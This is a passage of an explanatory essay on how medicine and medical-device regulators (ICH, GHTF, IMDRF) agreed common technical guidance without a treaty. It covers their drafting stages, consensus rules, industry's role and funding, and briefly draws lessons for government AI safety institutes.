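# How medicine and medical device regulators harmonized guidance without a treaty, and what AI safety institutes could borrow

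## Why regulators built these forums

Since 1990, the national agencies that regulate medicines and medical devices have written much of their technical guidance together. They do this in regulator forums, which are standing groups of national regulators that agree on common guidance without a treaty. The guidance is not binding. For medicines, the forum is the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), which had "Conference" in its name instead of "Council" until 2015. For devices, which range from bandages to pacemakers, it was first the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF) and then its successor, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

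A company may not sell a drug until a medicines regulator accepts the results of the company's laboratory, animal and human tests as proof that the drug is safe, that it works, and that the factory can make it to a consistent quality. Legislators built much of this system after disasters. The MSF Access Campaign traces the US drug law of 1938 to a mass poisoning by a medicine containing a toxic solvent, and the 1962 amendments to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Device regulators require more of riskier products. A maker of bandages may have to do little more than register, while a maker of heart valves has to produce clinical evidence before the first sale. In the European Union, private firms designated by governments do much of the checking of devices.

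An approval holds only in the country or region that grants it, so a company that wants to sell in Tokyo, Chicago and Munich needs three. By the 1980s, the three authorities were asking broadly the same questions but required different tests to answer them.

### One test, two lengths

Before a company may sell a drug that patients will take for months or years, it has to test for harm by dosing animals over a long period. Regulators ask for this chronic toxicity testing in a rodent, usually the rat, and a nonrodent, often the dog. When officials and company scientists from Europe, Japan and the United States compared their practices in 1991, they found a scientific consensus that six months was long enough for rodents, but no consensus for nonrodents. According to ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998), companies were running overlapping studies, one of six months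 and another of twelve, to satisfy all the regulators.

The three authorities each reviewed the evidence, then together examined 16 cases that deserved a closer comparison of the six-month and twelve-month data. In some, the second six months had revealed nothing new. In others, the regulators could not agree whether the two studies were similar enough to compare. In a number of cases, effects had appeared by month twelve that nobody had seen by month six. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would, or could, have detected these effects, and nine months became the common recommendation in September 1998. They never agreed on what the late effects meant for patients, but a study length that all three could accept was enough for a company to plan one study instead of two.

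Even then, the agreed study length was flexible. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the text for American companies in *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999), it added that six-month studies might be enough for drugs that people take only occasionally, such as migraine treatments. Twelve-month studies might be more appropriate for the first drug of a new class, where there is little experience of long-term harm. European law continued to accept six-month studies, so a company with a novel drug could still face a longer study in the United States after harmonization.

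Not every ICH topic began with a mismatch of this kind. Critics writing in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* point to cancer testing, where the agencies of North America, Western Europe and Japan had all required the same long studies, typically of 18 to 24 months, in both rats and mice since the late 1970s. Industry participants and the European and Japanese regulators used the ICH to push for requiring only one species. Whatever its scientific merits, this was a proposal to require less testing where the regions already agreed. The phrase "unnecessary duplication" can describe both removing differences between regions and reducing requirements they share, so it is worth checking which one a particular guideline does.

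### Who wanted common requirements

The legal scholar Ayelet Berman gives the fullest account of the motives in *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* (2011), drawing on interviews, speeches and conference records. Companies stood to save money on repeated studies and gain some certainty about what regulators would require of them and their competitors. Patients stood to get new drugs sooner, and fewer people and animals would undergo tests whose results were already known. Governments that paid for medicines hoped that cheaper development would lower prices.

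According to Berman, the regulators' own reasons did most to get the project started. The European Commission had spent years aligning the drug rules of its twelve member states and expected to finish in 1992. It could now speak for Europe as one party, and it wanted to extend the method to Japan and the United States. The three together made up about 95% of the market. The FDA had long felt no need to cooperate, because its rules were the strictest and its market was the largest, so foreign companies followed its rules anyway. By the late 1980s that position looked less secure, since companies might begin to seek approval first in a single European market. In May 1990 the FDA's acting commissioner, James Benson, argued for harmonized requirements so that American industry would not be at a disadvantage.

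The FDA also faced criticism at home for a "drug lag", the delay between a drug's approval in Europe and in the United States. AIDS activists were demanding faster reviews, but the agency was close to financial collapse. In November 1991, the government proposed international harmonization among its reforms to shorten drug development. Common requirements could relieve some of the pressure on the FDA by letting it share the work of writing standards and make better use of what foreign agencies had already learned about a product.

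Companies were not united behind harmonization. Some managers cared more about this year's cash flow than about savings a decade away, and European firms that had worked hard to enter Japan's closed market were not eager to make entry easier for rivals. Berman concludes that the Commission led the effort and had to persuade the industry to support it, but the industry associations backed the plan from the beginning, and one of them hosted the founding meeting. Her account may give the Commission somewhat too much credit, since it relies heavily on speeches by Fernand Sauer, who ran the Commission's pharmaceuticals unit.

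### How the forums began

The Commission opened talks with the American and Japanese authorities in 1988, and plans took firmer shape at a World Health Organization (WHO) conference of drug regulators in Paris the following year. In April 1990 the European industry association hosted a meeting in Brussels at which, as a historical overview from the European Medicines Agency, or EMA, recounts, the parties set up a steering committee for the ICH. There were six founding parties, a regulator and an industry association from each region:

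| Region | Regulator | Industry association |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | European Commission | European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations |
| Japan | Ministry of Health and Welfare | Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association |
| United States | Food and Drug Administration | Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (under an earlier name) |

The WHO, Canada and the European Free Trade Association came as observers. The first full conference followed in Brussels in November 1991.

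Device regulators copied the idea quickly. In September 1992 officials and industry representatives from the European Union, the United States, Canada and Japan met in Nice to see whether a similar partnership could work, and the GHTF held its first meeting in January 1993. Australia joined at the second meeting that November, though IMDRF's *GHTF Archives* lists it among five founding members. The official aims were patient safety and wider access to useful devices. Trade also mattered. According to The Gray Sheet's *International Quality Systems Guidance Document to Be Developed*, a trade-press report on the first meeting, the task force was meant to clear obstacles to mutual recognition agreements, under which one country accepts another's inspections or certificates in place of its own.

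The GHTF began by setting up study groups to compare national rules, with no committee to govern them. By February 1998 the groups had several documents ready for publication or comment, on subjects such as auditing manufacturers and reporting accidents. The members then realized that they had no procedure for consulting on a document or approving one. According to IMDRF's *GHTF History*, they held the documents back and began writing procedures. Members found the first attempt too prescriptive, and the GHTF accepted a set only in September 2000, more than seven years after its first meeting.

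The GHTF's successor, the IMDRF, began with a narrower leadership. Device regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United States met with the WHO in Ottawa on 6 and 7 October 2011 to establish it. The founding statement, IMDRF (2011), limited the Management Committee to regulatory officials but let working groups draw on outside experts, including those from industry. The GHTF disbanded in November 2012. Gaffney (2012), in *GHTF Says Final Goodbyes, Shutters Website*, called the GHTF arguably the most successful attempt yet to harmonize device standards and noted that countries outside it had often adopted its guidance.

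On 23 October 2015, the ICH became an association under Swiss law. It had an assembly of all its members, and by then only regulators could vote on guidelines. A Swiss association is a private-law body, a form that many international sports federations use. It can employ staff, hold money and sign contracts. Its members create it by adopting articles of association, so foreign ministries don't have to negotiate it and parliaments don't have to ratify it.

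### Why none of this took a treaty

Drug laws mostly state what a company must prove and let the regulator decide which studies will prove it, normally including how many months the company should dose a dog. Three agencies could therefore agree on nine months in a meeting, and each could start accepting nine-month studies under powers it already had. They could not change the European rule on six-month studies this way, because it was set in a directive, which is legislation. The guideline's drafters could only note the rule and work around it. The IMDRF later made a policy of staying within this limit. Medtech Insight's *With Transition To IMDRF, Focus Shifts To Convergence On Discrete Regulatory Practices* reported that its working groups would take up practical issues that no country would need new legislation to implement.

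The founders of the ICH chose not to work through the WHO, a treaty-based organization whose constitution gives it the task of developing international standards for pharmaceuticals and which had been active in the field in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Berman gives three reasons. Most of the WHO's members were developing countries, which were mainly concerned with generic medicines and had little interest in rules for registering new ones. Coalitions within the organization tended to block progress. The founders also wanted industry associations as co-sponsors, which the WHO's rules would not have allowed. The Europeans already had a working model in their own network of national regulators, who consulted industry as they worked, and nobody else had a better one.

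The founders also saw little need for a new treaty among themselves. They expected to finish in three or four years. A treaty would have drawn in politicians, who generally preferred to leave such matters alone, and once the parties saw that everyone was keeping to the informal agreement, a binding one seemed unnecessary. The FDA's governing statute now makes it part of the agency's mission to work with other countries to harmonize requirements.

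### Treaties, standards and guidelines

None of the forums' documents is a treaty, which is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. A state usually has to ratify a treaty, often with its parliament's consent, and a state that breaks one commits a legal wrong against the others.

Standards in the engineering sense come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, many of them private. Committees of experts, a large share of them from industry, write specifications for products or management systems. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The regulator forums have worked alongside these bodies. In 1998 the GHTF sought a formal link with the ISO committee on quality management for medical devices. According to the ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*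 (2021), the ICH decided in 2006 to stop developing technical specifications on its own and to work on them with standards organizations, so that hospitals and regulators could exchange data in the same formats.

A regulators' guideline, or guidance, is a technical document that explains how to meet a legal requirement but creates no legal duty itself. The FDA's notice on the nine-month study includes the usual statement that the guidance "does not operate to bind FDA or the public", and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. A guideline differs from an ISO standard in that the agency that will judge a company's application helped write it. A company that departs from the guideline has to persuade that agency that its alternative is as good, and with years of work at stake, most would think hard before trying.

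Regulators harmonize when they adopt the same technical documents, standards and scientific principles. Convergence is a broader term, which IMDRF (2024) defines in its terms of reference as a voluntary process by which countries' requirements and approaches become more alike over time, partly through harmonization and partly because the agencies come to use similar practices and procedures. Two regulators that inspect factories in much the same way have converged, even if they have never adopted a common text on inspection.

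A national regulator implements an agreed document by putting it into its own rules, guidance or daily practice. Until an agency does this, a company has only the forum's document as a guide to what the agency will accept. The FDA published draft guidance on the nine-month study in November 1997, asked for comments and received none. The ICH's steering committee approved the final text on 2 September 1998, and the FDA published it as American guidance, with its list of exceptions, on 25 June 1999.

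Governments have recently set up AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to test advanced AI models and publish guidance on their safety or security. Several of these institutes have worked together in a network since November 2024. Like the drug and device regulators, they risk putting the same few companies through different tests for the same dangers, and they have no treaty to resolve this. But most of them don't license anything, so a developer can ignore their guidance without losing access to a market. The history of the drug and device forums can help show how much of the method works without that threat.

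## How a guideline is drafted and agreed

The people who draft a forum's document have to get the science right and persuade every agency to agree on a text it will be willing to apply to real products. Both the ICH and the IMDRF take each draft through a fixed series of stages, and it must be approved before it moves to the next. The ICH's procedure is much more demanding.

### How the ICH picks a topic

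The ICH takes on new topics once a year. According to the FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a manual for the agency's own staff, the cycle starts in autumn, when the Management Committee, the smaller body that runs the organization, sets the criteria. Proposals are usually due in early December. Each party on the committee ranks them, the committee adds up the rankings in March, and the Assembly chooses at its spring meeting. Any member or observer may propose a topic, according to *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (2020), a presentation by the European officials Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy.

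A good proposal can still fail if there aren't enough people to work on it. The ICH runs about 30 or more working groups at a time, with over 700 experts in total. Before ranking a proposal, the FDA asks its offices about the idea's merits and the staff the work would need.

Once the Assembly has approved a topic and a short outline, an informal working group writes a concept paper that describes the problem, lists the issues the guideline should settle and estimates a timetable. Everyone in the group must agree on the paper, and the Management Committee must approve it. An expert working group, usually made up of the same people, then takes over. The concept paper sets the limits of the eventual guideline, so a party that wants to keep a subject out has its best chance at this stage.

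An expert working group can have up to 25 members. The three founding regulators must appoint experts to every group and may send two each. Other parties can generally send one but don't have to.

### The five steps

In Step 1, the experts write a draft and negotiate until they agree on it. A rapporteur, typically from the party that proposed the topic, leads the technical work. A regulatory chair, from one of the regulators on the Management Committee, keeps the group to its scope and timetable.

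The step ends when each party's lead expert signs the draft on behalf of their organization, so the FDA's lead must first get agreement within the agency. During drafting, the FDA's experts consult a group of senior colleagues from the offices the guideline would affect. Other senior scientists check the draft against American law and the agency's policy, and the directors of those offices, or people they choose, have two weeks for a final review.

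Administrative law can delay a draft even when nobody objects to it on scientific grounds. For instance, the Paperwork Reduction Act applies if a guideline would have companies give the US government a new kind of information. The FDA warns its staff that the delay would probably be "incompatible with harmonization efforts", so they have to spot the problem early and look for a way around it.

The whole Assembly, including the industry associations, endorses the draft in Step 2a, and the regulators alone endorse it in Step 2b. The ICH then posts the text on its website.

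In Step 3, the consultation, each regulator publishes the draft and collects comments in its own region, while agencies and industry associations from elsewhere can send comments directly to the ICH's secretariat. The FDA tells its staff to publish promptly, because a long delay in one country holds up the experts, who have to consider everyone's comments together.

The experts then revise the draft and sign it again. The FDA says every party's lead signs at this point, but Lindstrom and colleagues list only the regulators' experts. Lindstrom and colleagues are probably right, since a 2016 trade report, RAPS's *ICH offers updates on new members*, describes regulators' experts signing off two separate texts at Step 3.

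The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final guideline in Step 4, and each puts it into practice at home in Step 5. By then, an FDA office reviewing the text can correct spelling and formatting, but any change of substance has to go back to all the parties. When the FDA writes its own guidance, an office that reviews the text near the end can still ask for a significant policy change.

### The IMDRF's seven stages

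The regulators on the IMDRF's Management Committee make all of the forum's decisions. The committee meets in person in March and September, and by video or telephone in January and June. The forum's current operating procedures (IMDRF, 2025) divide the life of a document into seven stages.

A guideline starts as a work proposal, which can come from regulators at any level of membership, regional groups of regulators or the forum's industry group. The committee looks at the scope, the timetable and any existing documents on the subject, and decides whether the working group should be open to outside experts. It generally keeps a group closed when the members will have to exchange confidential information or discuss how their own agencies operate. If the committee turns down a proposal from industry, a regional group or a more junior member, the secretariat has to explain why in writing.

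The working group is then expected to finish in 18 to 24 months. In the second stage, it writes a working draft. Members can show the draft to experts in their own organizations, but the IMDRF does not publish it. The group needs the committee's permission to change the project's scope. If the project turns out to be too big, the group can ask to split it into several documents with a new timetable. The committee can replace a chair who is taking the work in a direction it does not support.

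At the third stage, the committee decides whether to put the draft out for comment. It checks whether the draft matches the approved proposal and whether the group has followed the procedures. It can send the draft back, normally with directions rather than a rewritten text, or end the project. Otherwise the draft goes to the fourth stage, a public consultation that generally lasts no more than three months.

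In the fifth stage, the working group has to agree that it has dealt with the comments. The committee then endorses the document, returns it for more work or drops it. It usually decides in a closed, face-to-face session, although it can approve revisions of older documents by teleconference. Publication is the sixth stage and implementation the seventh. IMDRF warns that a regulator may need at least a year after publication to implement a document.

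The committee considers each document for review, typically three years after publication. Every January the secretariat gives the committee a list of the documents that are due. A revision has to go through the same stages as a new document, but the secretariat can fix small things like dead links without setting up a working group.

### When members disagree

In the ICH, the rapporteur first tries to settle a dispute within the working group. If the rapporteur is from industry, the regulatory chair can call a regulators-only meeting. The chair can also have the group record serious differences. If the rapporteur and the chair still can't bring the group to agreement, the chair takes the matter to the Management Committee.

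Parts of this arrangement date from 2012. *Revised ICH process* (2012), a news item from the consultancy NSF Health Sciences, traces them to the Mediator affair, a French scandal over a diabetes drug that doctors had widely prescribed for weight loss and that damaged patients' heart valves. After the scandal, the European Commission insisted that regulators have more say in choosing topics and writing guidelines. The ICH created the post of regulatory chair and added a procedure for deadlock at Step 1. It also allowed the three regulators to adopt a concept paper by themselves when the six founding parties could not agree on the need for a new topic.

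By 2015, regulators no longer needed the industry associations' consent to adopt a guideline, although experts from both regulators and industry still wrote it (Milmo, 2015, *ICH Prepares for Major Reform*).

*ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), a presentation by the chair of the Assembly, describes what happens when regulators disagree with each other. The Assembly decides by consensus and votes only in exceptional cases. Each member normally has one vote, but only regulators may vote on guidelines. The articles of association set the voting procedure.

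The IMDRF's operating procedures have no such fallback for technical documents, although they allow votes on other matters. For example, three-quarters of the Management Committee can suspend a member, or admit an observer when the members are not unanimous. The forum's terms of reference require consensus on documents but let a member opt out of implementing one in exceptional cases, so a regulator that cannot use a document can still let the others go ahead.

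So the ICH can outvote a regulator that holds out, while the IMDRF has to persuade it or let it stand aside. The difference may be smaller in practice. The ICH expects its regulators to implement what the Assembly adopts, but a vote does not change national rules. If the others adopted a guideline over the FDA's objections and the FDA declined to use it, companies would face the same conflicting requirements as before. The vote is probably most useful for discouraging minor objections and when the regulator in the minority can accept the result.

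### Five years on good clinical practice

Good clinical practice is the ICH's standard for running trials in people. It covers what companies, ethics committees and the doctors who run the trials must do to protect participants and produce reliable data. The ICH calls it E6, and the third revision is E6(R3).

According to the document history in the ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), the first version went out for consultation on 27 April 1995, and the steering committee approved the final text about a year later, on 1 May 1996. The ICH made editorial corrections the next month, then left the text unchanged for twenty years. At a meeting in Japan in November 2016, it inserted an addendum into the existing text, which became E6(R2). At the same meeting, the Assembly backed a plan for a more thorough "renovation" of the ICH's guidance on clinical trials, which led to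 E6(R3).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The Assembly chose E6(R3) as a topic |
| November 2019 | The working group finished its concept paper |
| 19 May 2023 | The Assembly endorsed the main text for consultation (Step 2) |
| 6 November 2024 | The Assembly endorsed Annex 2 for consultation (Step 2) |
| 6 January 2025 | The regulators adopted the main text (Step 4) |
| 3 June 2026 | The regulators adopted Annex 2 (Step 4) |

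The main text took just over five years from concept paper to adoption. The experts took 42 months to write the draft and reach Step 2, and consultation, revision and adoption took just under 20 more.

The document history gives dates but no reasons, though the size of the job must explain much of the timing. The working group was replacing the old guideline with a set of general principles, a first annex on how to apply them and a second annex on less traditional trials. According to the EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the experts developed the principles and Annex 1 together to keep them consistent. They also had to build on E8, the ICH's general guideline on clinical studies, which was part of the same renovation.

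European officials had also asked EU member states for comments on the concept paper in November 2019, and five replied. In June 2020 they presented the project at a workshop with groups that represent patients and health professionals. The COVID-19 pandemic had started by then, which probably made work harder for regulators and for people who run trials.

Annex 2 covers trials that take place partly outside clinics, are run within ordinary medical care, or use data from sources such as health records. It fills about 12 pages of the consolidated guideline, compared with about 50 for the principles and Annex 1, but took almost 19 months to go from consultation to adoption, nearly as long as the main text took. *New version of ICH GCP Guideline E6(R3) on Good Clinical Practice*, a note from the law firm Plesner, had anticipated a final version in mid-2025, about a year earlier than it came.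 This suggests that much of the time after Step 2 does not depend on how much there is to revise. A 12-page annex has to go through the same regional consultations and internal agency clearances as a guideline four times as long.

The number of parties may also affect how long a guideline takes. The six founding parties took a year to get the original E6 from consultation to approval. The ICH had 17 members when work on E6(R3) was starting and 25 by June 2026, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's notice *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). But trials have also become more complicated since 1995, so the larger membership can't be the only reason the process now takes longer.

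Five years is not unusual for the ICH. RAPS's trade report *ICH updates after Singapore assembly meeting* shows that working groups finished concept papers for six topics at the November 2019 meeting. Regulators were already implementing one of the resulting guidelines, on tracking where a gene therapy travels in the body, in 2023. They adopted another, on keeping viruses out of biotechnology products, in late 2023, four years after the meeting.

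Other projects from that meeting took longer than E6(R3). *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that ICH did not adopt the guideline on safety data for drugs already on the market until November 2025. The guideline on adaptive trials, which researchers can modify as results come in, was then still in consultation, six years after its concept paper.

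Even the quickest of these took well over the 18 to 24 months that the IMDRF allows. The comparison favors the IMDRF, though, because its figure is a target and the ICH's figures are actual times.

### What consensus costs

The best argument for consensus is that agencies are more likely to use rules they have already accepted. The ICH's method makes them settle many of their disagreements early. By the time the FDA publishes an ICH guideline as its own guidance, its scientists have approved the substance twice, once before the consultation and once after it, so they have little left to argue about.

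The gene therapy guideline is a good example of this process working. The review article *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* reports that agencies in the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada have put the guideline into practice, and that companies now face materially fewer country-specific demands for this kind of study. It was also one of the faster projects from 2019, so agreement isn't always slow.

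The WHO has relied on consensus for a similar reason, to win governments' support so that they carry out what they agree. But *Expanding the Core Foundations of Global Health Law through a Pandemic Agreement* suggests, in its account of the 2025 vote on that agreement, that the custom may need rethinking. Slovakia asked for a vote instead of letting the text pass by consensus, and 124 countries voted in favor, none voted against, and 11 abstained. A global body can go ahead without a few reluctant governments, but drug regulators have less room to do so because a common guideline that leaves out the United States or the European Union saves companies much less work.

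Delay is the most obvious drawback, and it affects old guidelines as well as new ones. Nobody wants to reopen a text that took five years to agree, which may be part of why the first version of E6 lasted so long.

Science can move ahead of a guideline. The ICH's guideline on manufacturing changes in biological products, Q5E, predates cell therapies as a distinct class of medicine. It relies on chemical and physical comparisons, which *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* finds a poor fit for living cells, because their behavior is often what matters. Members agreed on Q5E by consensus, and American, European and Japanese regulators still use it as their default, including for products it doesn't suit very well.

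The complaint that consensus produces vague rules is harder to prove. The nine-month animal study was a compromise, and it was specific. E6(R3) is looser. It calls for an approach "proportionate" to the risks of a trial, which leaves companies and inspectors plenty of room to disagree. But the guideline has to cover both small studies and trials with thousands of participants, and a single detailed rule would probably suit neither. The EMA presents this flexibility as a way to encourage new trial designs, so it doesn't necessarily mean the drafters failed to agree.

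More precise wording might not remove the differences. *Regulatory agilities impacting review timelines for Pfizer/BioNTech's BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* cites evidence that a company can submit the same manufacturing data in every country and still end up with different quality controls, because regulators review the data differently. These differences arise when each agency assesses the application, after the guideline has been written.

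The complaint about delay is better supported than the other. Working groups can reduce delay by separating what they have agreed on from what they haven't. The IMDRF lets them split a project for this purpose, and the ICH did something similar when it adopted the main text of E6(R3) before Annex 2 was ready. Waiting to adopt both together would have delayed the main text by almost 17 months.

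## What industry is allowed to do

In both the ICH and the IMDRF, company scientists help draft guidelines that will apply to their employers. Regulators usually give industry a smaller role when they write their own guidance. The FDA can ask outside experts for help with a guidance document, but they only advise, and an expert with a conflict of interest needs a waiver to take part. When someone suggested that the EMA write its own guidelines in joint working groups like the ICH's, the agency replied that direct cooperation of this kind was generally "not appropriate". Berman, who collected these examples, points out that an ICH guideline has the same status in Europe as one the EMA writes without industry.

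She argues that the founders of the ICH brought industry in mainly because they needed information. Companies did about 95% of drug development and kept much of what they learned secret. Outside the United States, a regulator often first heard of a new drug when the company applied to sell it. Multinational companies also knew where national rules differed, because they had to comply with all of them. And understaffed agencies could leave part of the work to the industry associations' scientists.

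The European Commission was also used to working with industry. It had consulted the European industry association constantly while aligning its member states' rules, and the association joined the Commission's first mission to Japan in 1987. In Europe, industry had only taken part in the discussions, but the ICH gave it permanent seats in the working groups and on the steering committee. The FDA was reluctant to work so closely with companies, and Berman links its change of mind to the drug lag and the agency's shortage of money.

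Regulators' need for information is a good reason to include company scientists in the working groups. It is a weaker reason to give industry associations a say in decisions, because a scientist can explain what a twelve-month dog study found without sitting on the committee that approves the guideline. The GHTF, the IMDRF and the ICH set different boundaries between advising and deciding.

### The GHTF's dispute over its own rules

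Regulators and industry both took part in the GHTF from 1992, and it had no governing committee. In 1998 its chair, Bruce Burlington of the FDA, set up a small group, made up only of regulators, to give the organization some direction. The group started work on operating procedures, which the FDA drafted.

The group took up the draft in June 1999, at the GHTF's meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, but did not reach consensus on accepting it. Industry members had not helped write it, according to IMDRF's *GHTF Organisational Structure*. After they commented, the new chair, Elizabeth Jacobson, called for a joint working group with one regulator and one industry representative from each of the five founding members. The working group was to review all the proposals, reconcile the differences and produce a text everyone could accept.

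In August 2000 the joint group posted three drafts online for comment, covering the GHTF's principles, its members' responsibilities and its operating procedures. All the members accepted them on 21 September. The new rules created a Steering Committee to govern the organization. The committee first met in Sydney at the end of February 2001.

Rewriting the draft rules with industry took about 15 months. Industry's comments were one obstacle to the earlier draft, which had also failed to win consensus in a group made up only of regulators. The chair gave industry an equal part in the rewrite, even though the rules covered how to run meetings and approve documents and had nothing directly to do with device safety.

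### Why the device regulators went on alone

Ten years later the regulators did act alone. After a meeting in February 2011, the GHTF's founding regulators announced that they would close it and form a new body without industry members. A GHTF spokesperson said the discussion "had been foreshadowed and was not unexpected". But the trade associations of Europe, the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia called the decision unilateral and said it came "without advance consultation", in a joint statement quoted in *Members Only*, a column in the trade magazine MPO.

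The GHTF said its founding regulators wanted to streamline their processes so that devices would reach the market sooner, and thought a forum led by regulators would do this best. The GHTF had already written a general model of device regulation, and the next task was guidance on how agencies should operate day to day. The new forum would still want advice from industry, and could also hear from health professionals, academics and consumers.

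Officials added to these reasons at a conference in October 2012. *Regulators, Industry Discuss Potential Impact of IMDRF* (Gaffney, 2012) quotes Jacqueline Minor of the European Commission as saying that after 20 years it was "time for a change". She wanted to avoid "lowest common denominator" results and to work with governments to change their laws where necessary. Her aim of changing laws is hard to reconcile with the IMDRF's policy of choosing topics that need no new legislation. Mike Ward of Health Canada said that drug regulators had taken years to develop standards for electronic applications, and that device regulators could not take that long.

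Among the IMDRF's first projects, the case for leaving industry out was stronger for a review of how agencies exchange accident reports, which is largely the agencies' own business, than for a system giving every device a unique identifier. Manufacturers would have to put those identifiers on their products, so they would know best what was practical.

Regulators may also have wanted to look more independent. SRA's *The future of the new GHTF* asked whether the change was a response to growing criticism that regulators were too close to industry. MPO's columnists noted that many of the European Commission's expert groups on devices had begun holding regulator-only sessions. The timing fits this explanation, although the officials quoted in these reports did not give it as a reason.

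Company representatives at the 2012 conference conceded that the GHTF had achieved less harmonization than they had hoped and that few developing countries had adopted its guidance. They worried mainly about access to regulators' discussions. Shamiram Feinglass of Zimmer, which makes artificial joints, accepted that regulators sometimes had to negotiate in private to move quickly, but said that "at some point, the door needs to be open". Philippe Auclair of Abbott was less concerned, saying that industry's influence "doesn't stop behind closed doors".

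A company can argue its case to individual national agencies before they meet, and large companies can do this in several countries at once.

MPO's columnists raised a different worry, that European regulators might be less willing to follow guidance that industry had not helped to agree on. But they also attribute the GHTF's influence in Europe more simply to the European officials who chaired some of the groups that wrote the guidance. One of these officials led the GHTF's work on clinical evidence and championed the revision of the European guidelines that drew on it. The IMDRF did not weaken this connection between European officials and international guidance.

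### The IMDRF's Industry Group

When the IMDRF first met in early 2012, its members had not settled what role industry would play (Gaffney, 2012, *IMDRF Concludes Inaugural Meeting, Looks to Assume GHTF Duties*). They took 13 years to set up a formal Industry Group. The group first met the Management Committee in Tokyo in March 2025, according to MedTech Europe's *News from Japan* (2025).

Two international trade associations, DITTA and GMTA, share the chair. DITTA represents makers of health software and of imaging and radiation therapy equipment, while GMTA represents medical technology companies more broadly. The group chooses its own members, but IMDRF's published terms of reference require those members to represent small and large companies and makers of different kinds of device.

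The group has up to six seats in the Management Committee's open sessions. It also meets with the committee twice a year, in the same weeks as the committee's own March and September meetings, and can bring more than six people. Regulators see the group's agenda well in advance. For the March meeting, the group sends a draft by 15 December, the committee discusses it in January, and the secretariat responds by 15 February. The two sides write a record before the meeting ends, and the IMDRF posts it online if the group agrees. It would be better if publication did not depend on the group's consent.

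Industry can use these meetings to propose new work, point out where countries apply existing guidance differently and suggest topics for joint workshops. It can also supply speakers, translators and money for training. This could give companies some influence over how officials learn to apply the guidance, although an IMDRF subcommittee oversees the training.

Under the terms of reference, the group has no part in the forum's decisions. Industry experts can still join working groups that the committee opens to outsiders. Companies have kept much of the opportunity they had under the GHTF to shape documents, but they can no longer delay them.

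### Seats and votes in the ICH

The ICH kept its industry associations as members and reduced their powers in stages. Under the original rules, Berman writes, the associations had the same drafting rights as the regulators. They could propose topics, they had as many seats as the regulators in the working groups and on the steering committee, and the parties decided by consensus. But only the regulators signed the final guideline. If an association strongly objected at that point, the regulators could agree to send the text out for more consultation.

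Regulators had long held final approval over guidelines, so their power to adopt them without industry's agreement, which Milmo reported in 2015, was a smaller change than it sounds. The 2012 reform of the earlier stages was probably a bigger one, because an industry association had previously been able to stop a guideline before it reached final approval. Gaffney (2012), in *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization Process*, noted that the ICH was the second such forum in a year to reduce industry's role, after the GHTF.

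The association that the ICH's members formed in October 2015 wrote the division of powers between regulators and industry into its rules. Industry members can vote on some matters in the Assembly, but not on adopting a guideline. They can appoint experts to working groups whose guidelines will affect them. According to Lindström-Gommers, industry members' main duty is to support compliance with the guidelines, while regulators' main duty is to implement them.

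The same reform brought in more of the industry. The three founding industry associations represented companies that develop new drugs. By October 2016, associations representing makers of generic drugs and over-the-counter medicines had joined. In June 2018, the Assembly elected the generics association and a biotechnology association to the Management Committee (ICH, 2018). Industry then had five of the committee's 13 seats.

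The associations' five seats matter because this committee recommends which topics to take up and which guidelines to adopt. They cannot outvote the regulators, but they can argue for their preferences before the Assembly decides. They may also disagree with one another more than they did in 1990, since a generics company and the company whose drug it copies often want different things.

Patient groups had no seat on the ICH when Berman wrote, and Lindström-Gommers listed none among its members and observers in 2016. Patient groups were less prominent when the ICH began, and people involved in it told Berman that these groups lacked the necessary scientific expertise. They could comment on a published draft, but by then the regulators and companies had already agreed on it. European officials' June 2020 workshop on the good clinical practice guideline involved some patient groups earlier,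 but it did not put them in the working group.

### Who pays

Until 2015 the ICH depended on industry for its secretariat and much of its money. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), which represents research-based drug companies worldwide, ran the secretariat from Geneva, and the three founding industry associations paid for it. IFPMA also signed the ICH's contracts, because the ICH had no legal existence. SRA's *ICH seeks independence from innovator industry funds, more members and legal status* described research-based companies as the ICH's major source of funds, and by the time of the 2015 reform the ICH was looking for ways to rely less on them.

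The members now pay annual fees. The 2017 budget was 1.7 million Swiss francs, and the secretariat had five staff, according to a directory of health organizations in Geneva (Graduate Institute, 2019). *ICH Transparency* (Brennan, 2017) reported that fees ranged from about $20,000 for ordinary members to about $238,000 for each founding member. The founding regulators now pay as much as the founding industry associations, but industry's share is still large. At $238,000 each, the three founding associations together paid about $714,000, or just over 40% of the budget.

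IFPMA has become a standing observer, which cannot vote but can appoint experts to working groups. Its *How we are contributing to global pharmaceutical standards* (2024) describes IFPMA's role as promoting convergence and a common interpretation of the guidelines.

The fees don't cover what is probably the largest cost, the time of several hundred experts. Members pay for their own people to attend, which is easier for a large company than for a small agency. The GHTF rotated its chair and the location of its meetings, largely so that the same members would not always pay for the longest journeys. The IMDRF also rotates its chair and secretariat, and its members pay their own costs. This keeps the forum cheap to run and keeps a regulator in charge of the secretariat, but each new secretariat has to learn the job.

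Industry may not gain influence over the science by paying for a secretariat, since working groups write the guidelines. Berman is partly concerned with appearances. A regulator that accepts an office and staff from the companies it oversees will find it harder to convince the public that its decisions are independent, even if they are.

### The charge of capture

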